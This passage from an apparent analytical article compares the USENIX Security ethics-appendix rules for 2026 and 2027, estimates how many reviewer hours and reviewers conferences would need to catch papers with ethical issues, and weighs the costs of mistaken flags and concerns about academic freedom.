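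The conference demanded even more for 2026 and then relaxed its rules for 2027.

| | USENIX Security 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics appendix | Compulsory | Strongly encouraged |
| Expected content | Who could be affected and how, what the team did about it, and why it went ahead and published | Little for established methods, more for new or substantial risks |
| If the discussion is missing or inadequate | The chairs may reject the paper without review | Reviewers may ask for more information |
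| Rejection on ethical grounds | Possible | Possible |

The 2026 guidelines required authors to consider the effects of publication as well as those of the experiment, and stated that sometimes the right decision is not to do the research or not to publish it. Authors could also no longer justify a procedure merely by citing earlier papers that had used it, an excuse some NeurIPS reviewers had accepted.

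USENIX doesn't explain in its 2027 call why it dropped the compulsory appendix. One chair had told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections. A senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords or choose weaker ones. Hantke and colleagues still recommend a compulsory section, with clearly defined exceptions. The 2026 template of ACM CCS, another of the four main security conferences, follows the stricter USENIX policy. If only some of these conferences keep the requirement, researchers could compare the papers published with and without it.

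### What more review would cost

Suppose a conference with 20,000 submissions sends some of them to two ethics reviewers each. Assume that a review takes two hours, including any discussion with the authors, and that each reviewer handles five papers, the maximum NeurIPS asked for in 2026. Assume also that 8% of submissions (1,600) have an ethical issue.

The number of these the conference finds depends on how well it chooses papers for ethics review. If it sends 5% of papers, we assume that 35% of those sent have no issue, as at NeurIPS in 2021. If it sends 20%, we assume, optimistically, that it catches three quarters of the 1,600.

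| | 5% sent | 20% sent |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Ethics reviews | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Reviewer hours | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Ethics reviewers needed | 400 | 1,600 |
| Papers with an issue | 650 | 1,200 |
| Papers without an issue | 350 | 2,800 |
| Hours per issue found | 6 | 13 |

Going from 5% to 20% takes 12,000 more hours and finds 550 more papers with an issue, about 22 hours each. If authors change their research in a quarter of those cases, close to the more generous estimate for ICLR, each additional change takes nearly 90 hours. That would be little time to spend on a paper that could help someone build a weapon, but a lot for one that omits what annotators were paid. The hours in the table would all halve if a review took one hour and double if it took four.

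A shortage of ethics reviewers may limit conferences sooner than a shortage of hours. ICML had 56 ethics reviewers in 2026, and even the 5% option would need seven times as many. Smaller conferences have had fewer papers per reviewer. NAACL (2021) had 36 committee members for about 150 flagged papers, or roughly four papers each.

Mistaken flags also harm authors. Alikhani and Prabhakaran warn that too much flagging could delay valuable research. Protective work is especially likely to be flagged by mistake, because a paper on detecting misinformation or finding software flaws resembles a paper on causing harm. If a conference wrongly rejects such a paper, its authors may wait months for another chance to publish, although they can post a preprint in the meantime. Rejection can hurt defenders even when the objection is fair. One junior security researcher argued that rejection leaves the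 authors to look for a remedy alone, when publication would let many others help.

The burden varies by country because many researchers have no ethics board to approve their work. In 2026, USENIX asked authors without a board to say so, and ACM CCS treats a board's approval as neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. Both policies let these researchers submit, but they still have to defend their choices without the advice a board might have given. Early review by a conference could help them more than it helps researchers at a well-staffed university.

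Academic freedom is harder to weigh. One reader of Hullman's post called institutionalised ethics a code word for censorship that protects those in power. Hullman saw an element of power struggle in it, but doubted that censorship was the goal. A single conference can't silence researchers, because they can publish elsewhere, though this also lets them escape a justified objection. A shared committee or a flag that follows the paper would make that harder, but if several conferences relied on one committee, its mistakes and prejudices would affect all of them. Nishi and colleagues limit this danger by letting each conference judge the paper afresh, though their rule would then do less to stop researchers from resubmitting until a lenient reviewer lets the paper through.
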